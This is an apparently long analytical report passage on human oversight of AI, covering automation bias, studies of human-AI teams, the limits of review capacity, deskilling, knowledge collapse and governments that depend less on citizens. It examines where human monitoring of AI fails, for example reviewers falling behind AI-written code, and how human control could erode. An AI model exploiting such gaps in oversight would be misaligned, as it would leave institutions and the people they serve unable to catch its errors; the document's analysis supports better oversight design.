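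Warnings about particular cases seem more promising than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The result shows that machines can help people check machines, but researchers had inserted the errors by hand. Other models may detect such errors more easily than the ones models make naturally, some of which they would make themselves.

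*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Their clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of specialists who had not received one. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests they were not copying the assessment, but the comparison does not show how they would have responded to a wrong one.

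### Whether adding a person improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone, and both together. On the measures used, people and AI together did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

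This matters for oversight because the result depended on whether people or the machine performed better alone. Combinations beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the machine when the machine was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, much as the minister does.

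Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases. If so, human review helps most while machines are still worse than people, and it starts to do harm at about the point where, by this report's argument, people will need it most.

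Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, but newer ones have similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathers 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked about 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis itself relies on people checking a sample of machine work. Medical trials show a similar pattern. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform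 AI alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the experiments make people look worse at working with machines than they are. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. When participants received explanations of the machine's answers but never learned the correct ones, human–AI combinations performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the machine alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, although that estimate rests on 24 results and the true difference could easily be zero.

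If Berger and colleagues are right, people can learn to check a machine that outperforms them, given enough cases with known answers. A radiologist can find out within a couple of years whether a patient had cancer, but the results of a pension reform take decades to appear. The ministry therefore has few such cases for the decisions where it most needs them.

Institutions also have reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in charge. In the hotel-review task, human review led to four fewer correct answers in every hundred. An institution might accept that loss as protection in case the machine starts pursuing the wrong goal or someone tampers with it. But review gives that protection only if the reviewer would notice the problem, and people who overrule the machine in the wrong cases when it is working may not notice when it fails.

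### A combination that worked

The best evidence that human review can work well comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard procedure or screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

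Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and had the same rate of false alarms. Doctors diagnosed slightly fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), though the difference could be due to chance. AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

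The AI directed radiologists' attention rather than simply giving them an answer to approve. Two people still read the riskiest scans, and at least one read every other scan. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and machines generally do better together when they divide the work. The hospitals could also follow every woman for two years and count the cancers they had missed. The trial shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but not whether they improved on the AI, because it had no group whose scans only the AI read.

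Even in mammography, the result depends on how the human review is arranged. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment with 758 scans, half of them showing cancer. AI support reduced the share of cancers that pairs of radiologists found from 81% to 75%, but it also greatly reduced false alarms. Far fewer than half of the women screened in practice have cancer, so the Swedish trial is the better guide. But a hospital could not have known which result to expect without running a trial, and few ministries or companies test their own arrangements for human review in this way.

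### When there is too much to check

Human review also takes time that an institution may not have. If machines make 100,000 decisions a week and a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes 50,000 hours, or 1,250 people working 40 hours a week. If 0.5% of the decisions are wrong, there are 500 errors to find. A random 1% sample would need 12 or 13 reviewers, but would contain only about five of the errors.

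The table adds a third option, in which reviewers read the 5% of decisions that a risk score marks as most doubtful. It assumes that these decisions include half of all errors and that reviewers recognise 65% of the errors they see, roughly the rate at which the physicians in the skin-condition experiment resisted wrong advice.

| What people review | Reviewers needed | Errors they see each week | Errors they catch |
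|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,250 | 500 | 325 |
| A random 1% | 12.5 | 5 | About 3 |
| The riskiest 5% | 62.5 | 250 | About 163 |

A random sample is therefore almost useless for correcting individual mistakes. It is better for detecting changes in the overall error rate, but that takes time. Suppose the ministry's reviewers recognise every error in the sample, and the ministry raises an alarm whenever a week's sample contains ten or more. If the error rate doubled to 1%, the alarm would go off in about 54% of weeks, and the ministry would probably notice within a month.

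Faults that affect a small group are much harder to notice. If the machines mishandle 20 claims a week from people with an unusual work history, a weekly 1% sample has an 18% chance of including any of them. Over a year, the samples would include about ten, scattered among 52,000 other reviewed decisions, and somebody would have to notice what the ten had in common. The claimants might reveal the fault sooner by complaining, if they knew they had received too little.

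Reviewing the riskiest decisions, as the Swedish hospitals did with scans, catches far more errors per hour than reviewing a random sample. But a machine assigns the risk scores, so reviewers never see the errors in decisions it wrongly rates as low-risk. An institution that uses risk scores therefore still needs to review a random sample to find out what the scores miss.

#### A software company's reviewers

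*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where developers could not keep up with the code they had to review. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Another developer usually read a pull request before it became part of the product. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

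The company met its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

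People carefully reviewed more work than before, which these percentages don't show, but they were also responsible for much more unchecked work. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

So far, He and colleagues have found no sign that quality suffered. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they did not fix AI-written code unusually often in the following two weeks. The AI reviewers may have worked well, or much of the human review may have been unnecessary. But these measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its developers' use of it, so other firms may change more slowly.

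The company measured success by the number of pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the loss of human review. That loss happened because machines wrote faster than people could read, and nobody had to decide that human review no longer mattered. It is a small example of the competitive pressure in the second premise undermining the checks in the third.

### What the law requires

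Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

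The Act counts systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, so it would cover the machines that handle pension claims. It does not list machines that draft the regulations, although a mistake there could affect every pensioner. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch, so a ministry could appoint trained people who can stop the system without knowing whether they would notice the errors that justify stopping it.

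Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. The policies still make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can answer every objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

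The evidence on automation bias supports the first part of this criticism, but less completely than Green's conclusion suggests. The physicians in the skin-condition experiment rejected about two thirds of the wrong answers when their own answers had been right. A government that dropped the requirement would lose those corrections, and it might well use the algorithm anyway. Even a named overseer who cannot spot mistakes unaided gives a pensioner someone to appeal to, with legal authority to switch the system off when enough appeals arrive.

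This reply justifies keeping human oversight, but not treating it as proof that a system is safe. Green's own proposal, which is compatible with this reply, would require an agency that wants to adopt an algorithm to first justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The Swedish screening programme could meet that standard. Most pension ministries could meet it for claims by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers caught, but they would struggle to meet it for pension reforms.

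### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review gradually. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

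This order is sensible because the closest checks come when people know least about the machine. But a few hundred patients can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 clean cases, it could still be 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians would recognise every mistake, which they may not do if they see the AI's choice before making their own. Asking some physicians to prescribe first, without seeing the AI's answer, would be a stronger test.

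For acne, the remaining uncertainty is probably acceptable. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a patient who reacts badly will usually notice and can stop. A sample of 500 would be much too small for a drug that caused fatal reactions in one person in a thousand, or for pension decisions that claimants cannot easily check.

Utah and the software company both started with people reviewing nearly everything and moved towards less human review, but for different reasons. Utah set out its stages in advance, and the physicians' findings can show whether the next stage is safe. The company's reviewers fell behind, and AI reviewed what they couldn't get to. Reducing oversight is justified when earlier checks could have revealed a serious problem but didn't, and when the institution can return to closer checks if later samples look worse. An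 institution that reduces oversight because its people can't keep up has no new evidence that the machines deserve more trust.

The ability to go back to full human review is the harder condition to keep. A clinic that has relied on weekly samples for five years would need enough physicians who still had the skill to review every prescription. A ministry that went from 1,250 reviewers to 13 could restore the rule that a person approves every decision in an afternoon, but it would have too few reviewers to carry it out.

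## What happens to human expertise when machines do the work

The pensions ministry's 1,250 reviewers would have learned to judge claims by deciding them. Once machines decide the claims, the reviewers' skills may fade and new officials may never acquire them. Eventually there may be no one left who knows how to do the work. A ministry that checks its machines well in the first year could therefore become bad at it by the twentieth, even if the machines stayed the same.

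Medicine has names for some of these losses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing deskilling, which is losing an ability, from never-skilling, which is failing to develop one. They also describe mis-skilling, in which people learn a machine's mistakes as if they were correct.

### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.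 The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The later patients also included more men, but men have more adenomas, so that should have raised the detection rate. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which suggests that most of the growths they missed were less dangerous.

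A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

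| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group between the first period and the last. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had also practised for well over a year between the two periods, and the expected improvement could have hidden some loss.

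The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would be good news for a hospital whose AI breaks down for a few months, but less reassuring for human oversight, because doctors have to catch the AI's mistakes while they are using it.

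A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre for three years and found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. According to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, but the study's team included developers of the AI system. The Polish result is therefore a reason for concern, not an established effect, and *Augmentation or erosion* likewise treats it as a signal that needs testing.

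All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, and the AI only helped them look. Officials who hand their claims over entirely to AI would get no practice, and none of the three studies shows how quickly their skills would fade.

### Novices who never learn

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, calls the loss of training for new experts the "Missing Junior Loop". It treats experience as a stock that practice builds up and time wears away:

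change in experience = δ × *T*ᵞ × (*W* + σ*V*)¹⁻ᵞ − *dS*

*S* is the current stock of experience and *d* is the share of it that disappears each year. *T* is time spent in education, *W* is time spent doing routine work, and *V* is time spent practising in simulations. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulations are, γ measures how much of the skill people can learn from theory, and δ sets the overall speed of learning. The model multiplies education by practice, so someone who never practises gains no experience however long they study.

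Suppose γ is 0.3, meaning that the skill is mostly practical, and machines take over 90% of the routine work. In the long run, experience falls to 20% of its old level. Doubling the time spent in education would raise it only to 25%, while replacing the lost work with simulations half as useful as real work would raise it to 66%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the paper recommends simulated practice instead of more lectures.

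The loss would also be slow. If a profession loses 5% of its remaining experience each year, it still has about 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. A government that tested its human oversight during the first decade might find little wrong, even though the shortage of trainees that would cause the later failure had already begun.

Juniors who do routine work beside an experienced colleague learn procedures, and they also see which facts the colleague looks at and which to ignore. A new pensions official might learn this way that a two-year gap in someone's contributions is usually a clerical error. Without that knowledge, the official may not notice when a machine wrongly treats such a gap as real.

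#### The Codifier's Curse

Experienced officials face a different problem, because they help to automate their own jobs by supervising the machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Codifier's Curse". When an official corrects a machine's handling of an unusual claim, the correction becomes training data, and the next version of the machine may handle such claims alone. In the paper's model, each hour of expert checking adds to what machines can use, and it adds more when the system records the expert's work well.

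Experts could refuse to sell their knowledge, but one refusal achieves little if another expert will sell the same knowledge. Each expert therefore does better by taking the money, even if experts as a group would do better by refusing.

Pensioners benefit when a machine stops making a mistake, and experts who write down what they know have always made themselves easier to replace. This becomes a problem when combined with the Missing Junior Loop, because few young people are learning what the experts know while machines absorb it. When the experts retire, the machines may be the only place that knowledge remains. If a vendor owns the machines, the ministry may have to pay to use what its own officials worked out.

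Both mechanisms are theoretical. The paper cites the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations as consistent with the first, but the people who would have filled those jobs may be learning the work elsewhere. The loss to experts from the second depends on β, which the paper does not estimate. A machine would learn much less from a log that records only "approved" or "rejected" than from one that records the reasons.

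### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Knowledge could also disappear from a whole society. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this might happen even when every individual uses AI sensibly.

In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. People acquire both by making an effort to learn, but only specific knowledge motivates them, because each person's contribution to general knowledge mainly helps others. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug wants to fix their own program, and the explanation they post online is a by-product. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and new software appear, so people have to keep renewing it.

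AI enters the basic model by providing specific knowledge only. As its advice gets more accurate, people have less reason to learn for themselves, and they add less to the general knowledge that everyone uses. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, the stock in the next period is

*X*′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (*X* + λ*Ie*))

where *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast knowledge goes out of date. Effort rises with *X*, because specific facts are more useful to someone who understands the field, and falls as AI advice improves.

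Whether knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people change their effort when the reward for it changes. When the stock of knowledge, *X*, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. Knowledge can therefore collapse if the elasticity is above 4. For example, if a small stock of knowledge halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the previous effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half the previous effort, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, so it keeps shrinking towards zero.

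Below that line, AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't create a risk that it will fall to zero. Above it, a society's knowledge can stay high or fall to zero, depending on where it starts. More accurate AI makes the fall more likely, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge can no longer stay high. Sharing knowledge more widely protects a society, but only weakly. For very large communities, going from a thousand people to a million would roughly double the AI accuracy they could tolerate.

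Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that moderately accurate AI can be better for people in the long run than very accurate AI. If human knowledge has fallen too far, the best policy they find is to suspend AI advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, and then permanently limit the AI's accuracy.

#### How plausible a collapse is

An elasticity of 4 is high. A 10% drop in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that the whole result depends on this number and that nobody has measured it. They argue that doctors and engineers also keep learning because of licensing rules, liability and professional pride. The Stone Center's summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), agrees that in professions with mandatory training AI would erode shared knowledge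 without eliminating it.

There is some evidence of the first step. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents. They also dismiss the proposed limit on accuracy as unrealistic, because no company wants to make its product worse and a worldwide limit would be very hard to enforce.

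The most important objection to the model by Acemoglu and colleagues is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this objection much stronger. In an extension of the model that allows for this possibility, knowledge no longer falls to zero but can still settle at a low level.

Human control, though, depends on who understands the new knowledge. The model is about how good people's decisions are, and a machine's discovery can improve a decision even if nobody follows the reasoning. Discoveries about ageing that only machines understand might help a minister choose better regulations, but the minister might still have nobody who could tell whether the next regulation was a mistake. AI that adds to knowledge therefore does more to reduce the risk of collapse than the risk of losing control.

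### What voters learn at work

Non-experts also learn from their jobs. *The Division of Understanding*, by the economist Giampaolo Bonomi, models what voters learn at work. In his model, politicians put more effort into designing good policies when voters can tell good policies from bad ones.

At a port, a customs inspector knows a great deal about inspection rules and a terminal operator knows almost nothing about them. On a narrow issue like this, specialists on average understand about as much as coordinators, who know a little about every field. Coordinators do better on questions that cut across fields, such as whether to expand the port, because knowing more about customs does not make up for knowing nothing about rail transport.

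Suppose two economies produce the same amount, and in both, coordinators score 60 out of 100 on a test about port expansion and specialists score 20. If 30 of every 100 workers are coordinators and the rest are specialists, the average score is 32. If only 10 are coordinators, it is 24. The lower average would show up only in worse policies, because politicians would have less to fear from less informed voters.

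Firms can choose to automate coordination for even a small gain in productivity, even when automating specialist work would be better for society, because they don't lose money when voters understand less.

The Missing Junior Loop complicates the case for automating specialist work, because future coordinators might have trained by doing that work. Bonomi's model gives every worker a fixed amount of knowledge to divide among fields, so it does not show whether the supply of capable coordinators would last.

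Unequal understanding also affects who gets public money. Politicians in the model direct spending towards the groups most likely to notice it. Giving better-informed people more votes could make this worse, and well-informed groups may prefer to keep others uninformed. In that case it can be better to teach specialists about other fields without changing their jobs.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when their jobs involved related knowledge, and in a European Central Bank survey, people in supervisory roles knew more about inflation. Both patterns could arise because people choose jobs related to subjects that interest them. Bonomi notes that neither survey tests whether better-informed voters get better policies.

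### Earlier tools and machine teachers

People have long worried that tools would weaken their minds. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi observe that writing extended human memory instead, and that calculators raised expectations of mathematicians. They argue that after so many false alarms, people should be slower to believe the next one. But they accept that AI differs from earlier tools in one important way, because it can replace the reasoning itself, not only store or pass on the results.

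Earlier losses of skill were easy to bear partly because people could still check the tools' answers. Few people can extract a square root by hand, but anyone can check a calculator's answer by multiplying it by itself. Nobody can check a pension reform so simply, and officials who forget how to write one also lose much of their ability to recognise a bad one.

A more hopeful reply is that machines can teach people. Catalini and his co-authors expect AI to create personalised simulations that train them faster than ordinary work does. This is plausible for tasks with known answers. For example, a trainee could decide a thousand past pension claims in a few weeks and see the correct decision after each one.

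But people can do better work with a machine without learning from it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, yet showed no clear improvement when they had to work without it. A trainee could also learn the machine's mistakes (mis-skilling), which would be especially harmful if the trainee later had to check the same machine. Simulations for future overseers therefore need answers from sources other than the machine, such as court rulings or cases that experienced officials decided without its help.

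### A trained reserve

Perhaps society needs only a few people who can still do the work. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out older experts who pass on knowledge for its own sake. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, whose help in raising children may explain why humans live so long. Even a few such experts would keep adding to general knowledge after everyone else had stopped, so it could no longer fall to zero.

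The mathematics supports this, because any steady source of new knowledge keeps knowledge from getting stuck at zero. But the knowledge that remains might not be enough. A dozen experts might preserve the principles of pension law and still be unable to supervise machines that decide 100,000 claims a week. Somebody would also have to train replacements for the experts who retire.

Airlines have faced this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots must be able to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots responded wrongly and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often. American rules require airline pilots to make three take-offs and landings every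 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator. Since 2019 airlines have also had to train pilots to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. People who oversee machines mostly need mental skills like these.

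Aviation shows that institutions can preserve skills that machines have made mostly unnecessary. But every airliner carries at least two trained pilots, so aviation doesn't show that a small reserve of experts is enough. Regulators require pilots to practice, so an airline cannot gain an advantage by skipping practice, and a simulator can show within minutes whether a pilot has made a fatal mistake. A ministry could copy this system for processing claims, but it would have no simulator to show the results of a pension reform.

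Keeping people able to decide claims might take only a modest amount of staff time. If the ministry had 1,250 people each decide claims unaided for one day a month to stay in practice, this would take about as much time as 60 full-time jobs. The ministry could then return to full human review in an emergency, provided those people could leave their other work.

A private firm has as little reason to pay for such practice as to train junior accountants, and much of the benefit may go to the public. The economist Roger Myerson has suggested taxing AI to pay for education. If Catalini and his co-authors are right that theory without practice builds no experience, some of that money would have to pay people to do work that machines could do more cheaply. This paid practice would also have to begin while enough experienced people were still in work and able to teach the others.

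## Governments that no longer depend on their citizens

The fourth premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers, staff its offices and obey most laws without constant force. If machines met all these needs, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. A pensions ministry, for example, could lose much of its reason to serve pensioners even if all its experts kept up their skills.

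Elections, courts and officials' consciences restrain governments, as does governments' need for their citizens. The important question is how well the other restraints would work without that need. The best evidence comes from governments that need their people less than most do.

### What governments need from people

Suppose a child's education costs a government $120,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. If the government taxes earnings at 30%, it gets back $150,000, so the spending pays for itself even if ministers don't care about children. If machines do most of the well-paid work and schooling adds only $100,000 to lifetime earnings, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $90,000 on every pupil. It might still pay for schools, but it would need a reason other than tax revenue.

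This worry is known as the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that relies on income from AI earns little by making its citizens more productive. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached oil's share of revenue in Norway or Saudi Arabia, other governments would be in a similar position to those of the oil states.

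The comparison assumes that governments would receive the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers an economy in which much of the income goes to the owners of AI technology, who may be abroad. It notes that about a third of the cost of employing someone goes in tax, while profits are taxed much less. Suppose a worker costs a firm $60,000, including $20,000 in tax, and a machine can do the job for $10,000. Replacing the worker would add $50,000 to the firm's profit, on which a 15% tax would raise $7,500. If a foreign AI company charged enough to take most of the saving, the government might collect almost nothing. It would then be short of money and eager to please whoever could provide it, and those people would probably not be its citizens.

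*Position* (2026) therefore proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their people. The tax might raise enough to pay for pensions, but it would not restore the influence citizens had when the government needed their work.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If a government badly mistreats the people its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They may also refuse particular orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Local officials had no clear orders from Berlin and decided not to attack, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Machines programmed to break up illegal marches would have done so, unless the law reserved that decision for a person. Better surveillance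 might also have let the government arrest the organisers beforehand.

Civil servants, too, can refuse orders or leak what they know. Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons for a government to prefer machines, including that machines do not take bribes, build up their own power or challenge authority out of conviction. This can harm citizens, because an official who never acts on conviction will also carry out unjust orders.

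Automating this work could strengthen governments or weaken them. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) assume that a free society needs a balance between a capable state and people who can restrain it. They argue that advanced AI could create a "despotic Leviathan", a state with far more power to surveil and control people, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. In the second case, citizens would have little influence because the state itself could do little.

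The most general thing a government needs from its citizens is obedience, which they can withhold by protesting. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) tests how oil and gas revenue affects the chance that a nonviolent mass campaign begins. A little revenue raises the chance slightly, but a lot reduces it to almost nothing. The fourth premise would predict this if people are less likely to protest when the government can do without them. But oil money also pays for police and for subsidies that keep people content, and either could produce the same result.

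### Mass armies and the vote

The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that European states became more responsive partly because they needed their people's taxes and military service. Governments that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. In 1918, after four years of mass warfare, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

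These examples fit the theory, but many others do not. The Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army and no free elections, and the same is true of North Korea today. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. A mass army is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a broad right to vote, although it may have helped people win that right.

The end of governments' need for mass armies is a more relevant precedent for AI. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. People can evidently keep a right after the government stops needing what they originally gave in return. But both governments still had other reasons to listen to citizens, because they needed volunteers for their armies, taxpayers and officials.

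Kulveit and colleagues also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. If the need for educated workers led those governments to create a public that could demand democracy, a future autocrat with capable machines would have less reason to do the same. AI might then do more to stop autocracies from becoming democracies than to bring down existing democracies. Research on oil suggests something similar.

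### Oil and autocracy

In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described oil-funded Iran as a rentier state. Later scholars reversed an old slogan to summarise the idea as "no representation without taxation", according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries exporting more oil were more likely to have authoritarian governments, even outside the Middle East. He examined three explanations: oil can let rulers keep taxes low and reward supporters, pay for security forces that suppress opposition, and make a country richer without the spread of education and skilled work that often accompanies growth. AI could plausibly have all three effects.

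Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that such comparisons are misleading. Weak institutions might keep a country from developing industries other than oil and also keep it from becoming democratic. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself at different times, which removes the influence of any national characteristic that stays constant. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected, and only eight might have suffered.

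*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and identified two problems. First, many of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress in the same period. A study of oil producers alone could not show how democratic they would have become without oil. Second, most of the data came from before governments received much oil money. Until the 1970s, a few large foreign companies kept most of the income from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over the companies' operations or negotiated better terms.

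From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. This timing is good evidence for the rentier theory in particular, because the oil producers had oil all along and the change came when their governments began to collect the money. The difference adds up over time. An autocracy with a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year has a 45% chance of doing so within 30 years, compared with 26% if the yearly chance is 1%.

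Smith and Waldner doubt that oil wealth generally hinders democracy. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and the results in Africa and Southeast Asia are mixed. They argue that any political resource curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence disappears once they correct for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. In some regions oil may even have helped new democracies survive. So although oil tends to hinder democracy, its effect depends heavily on local history.

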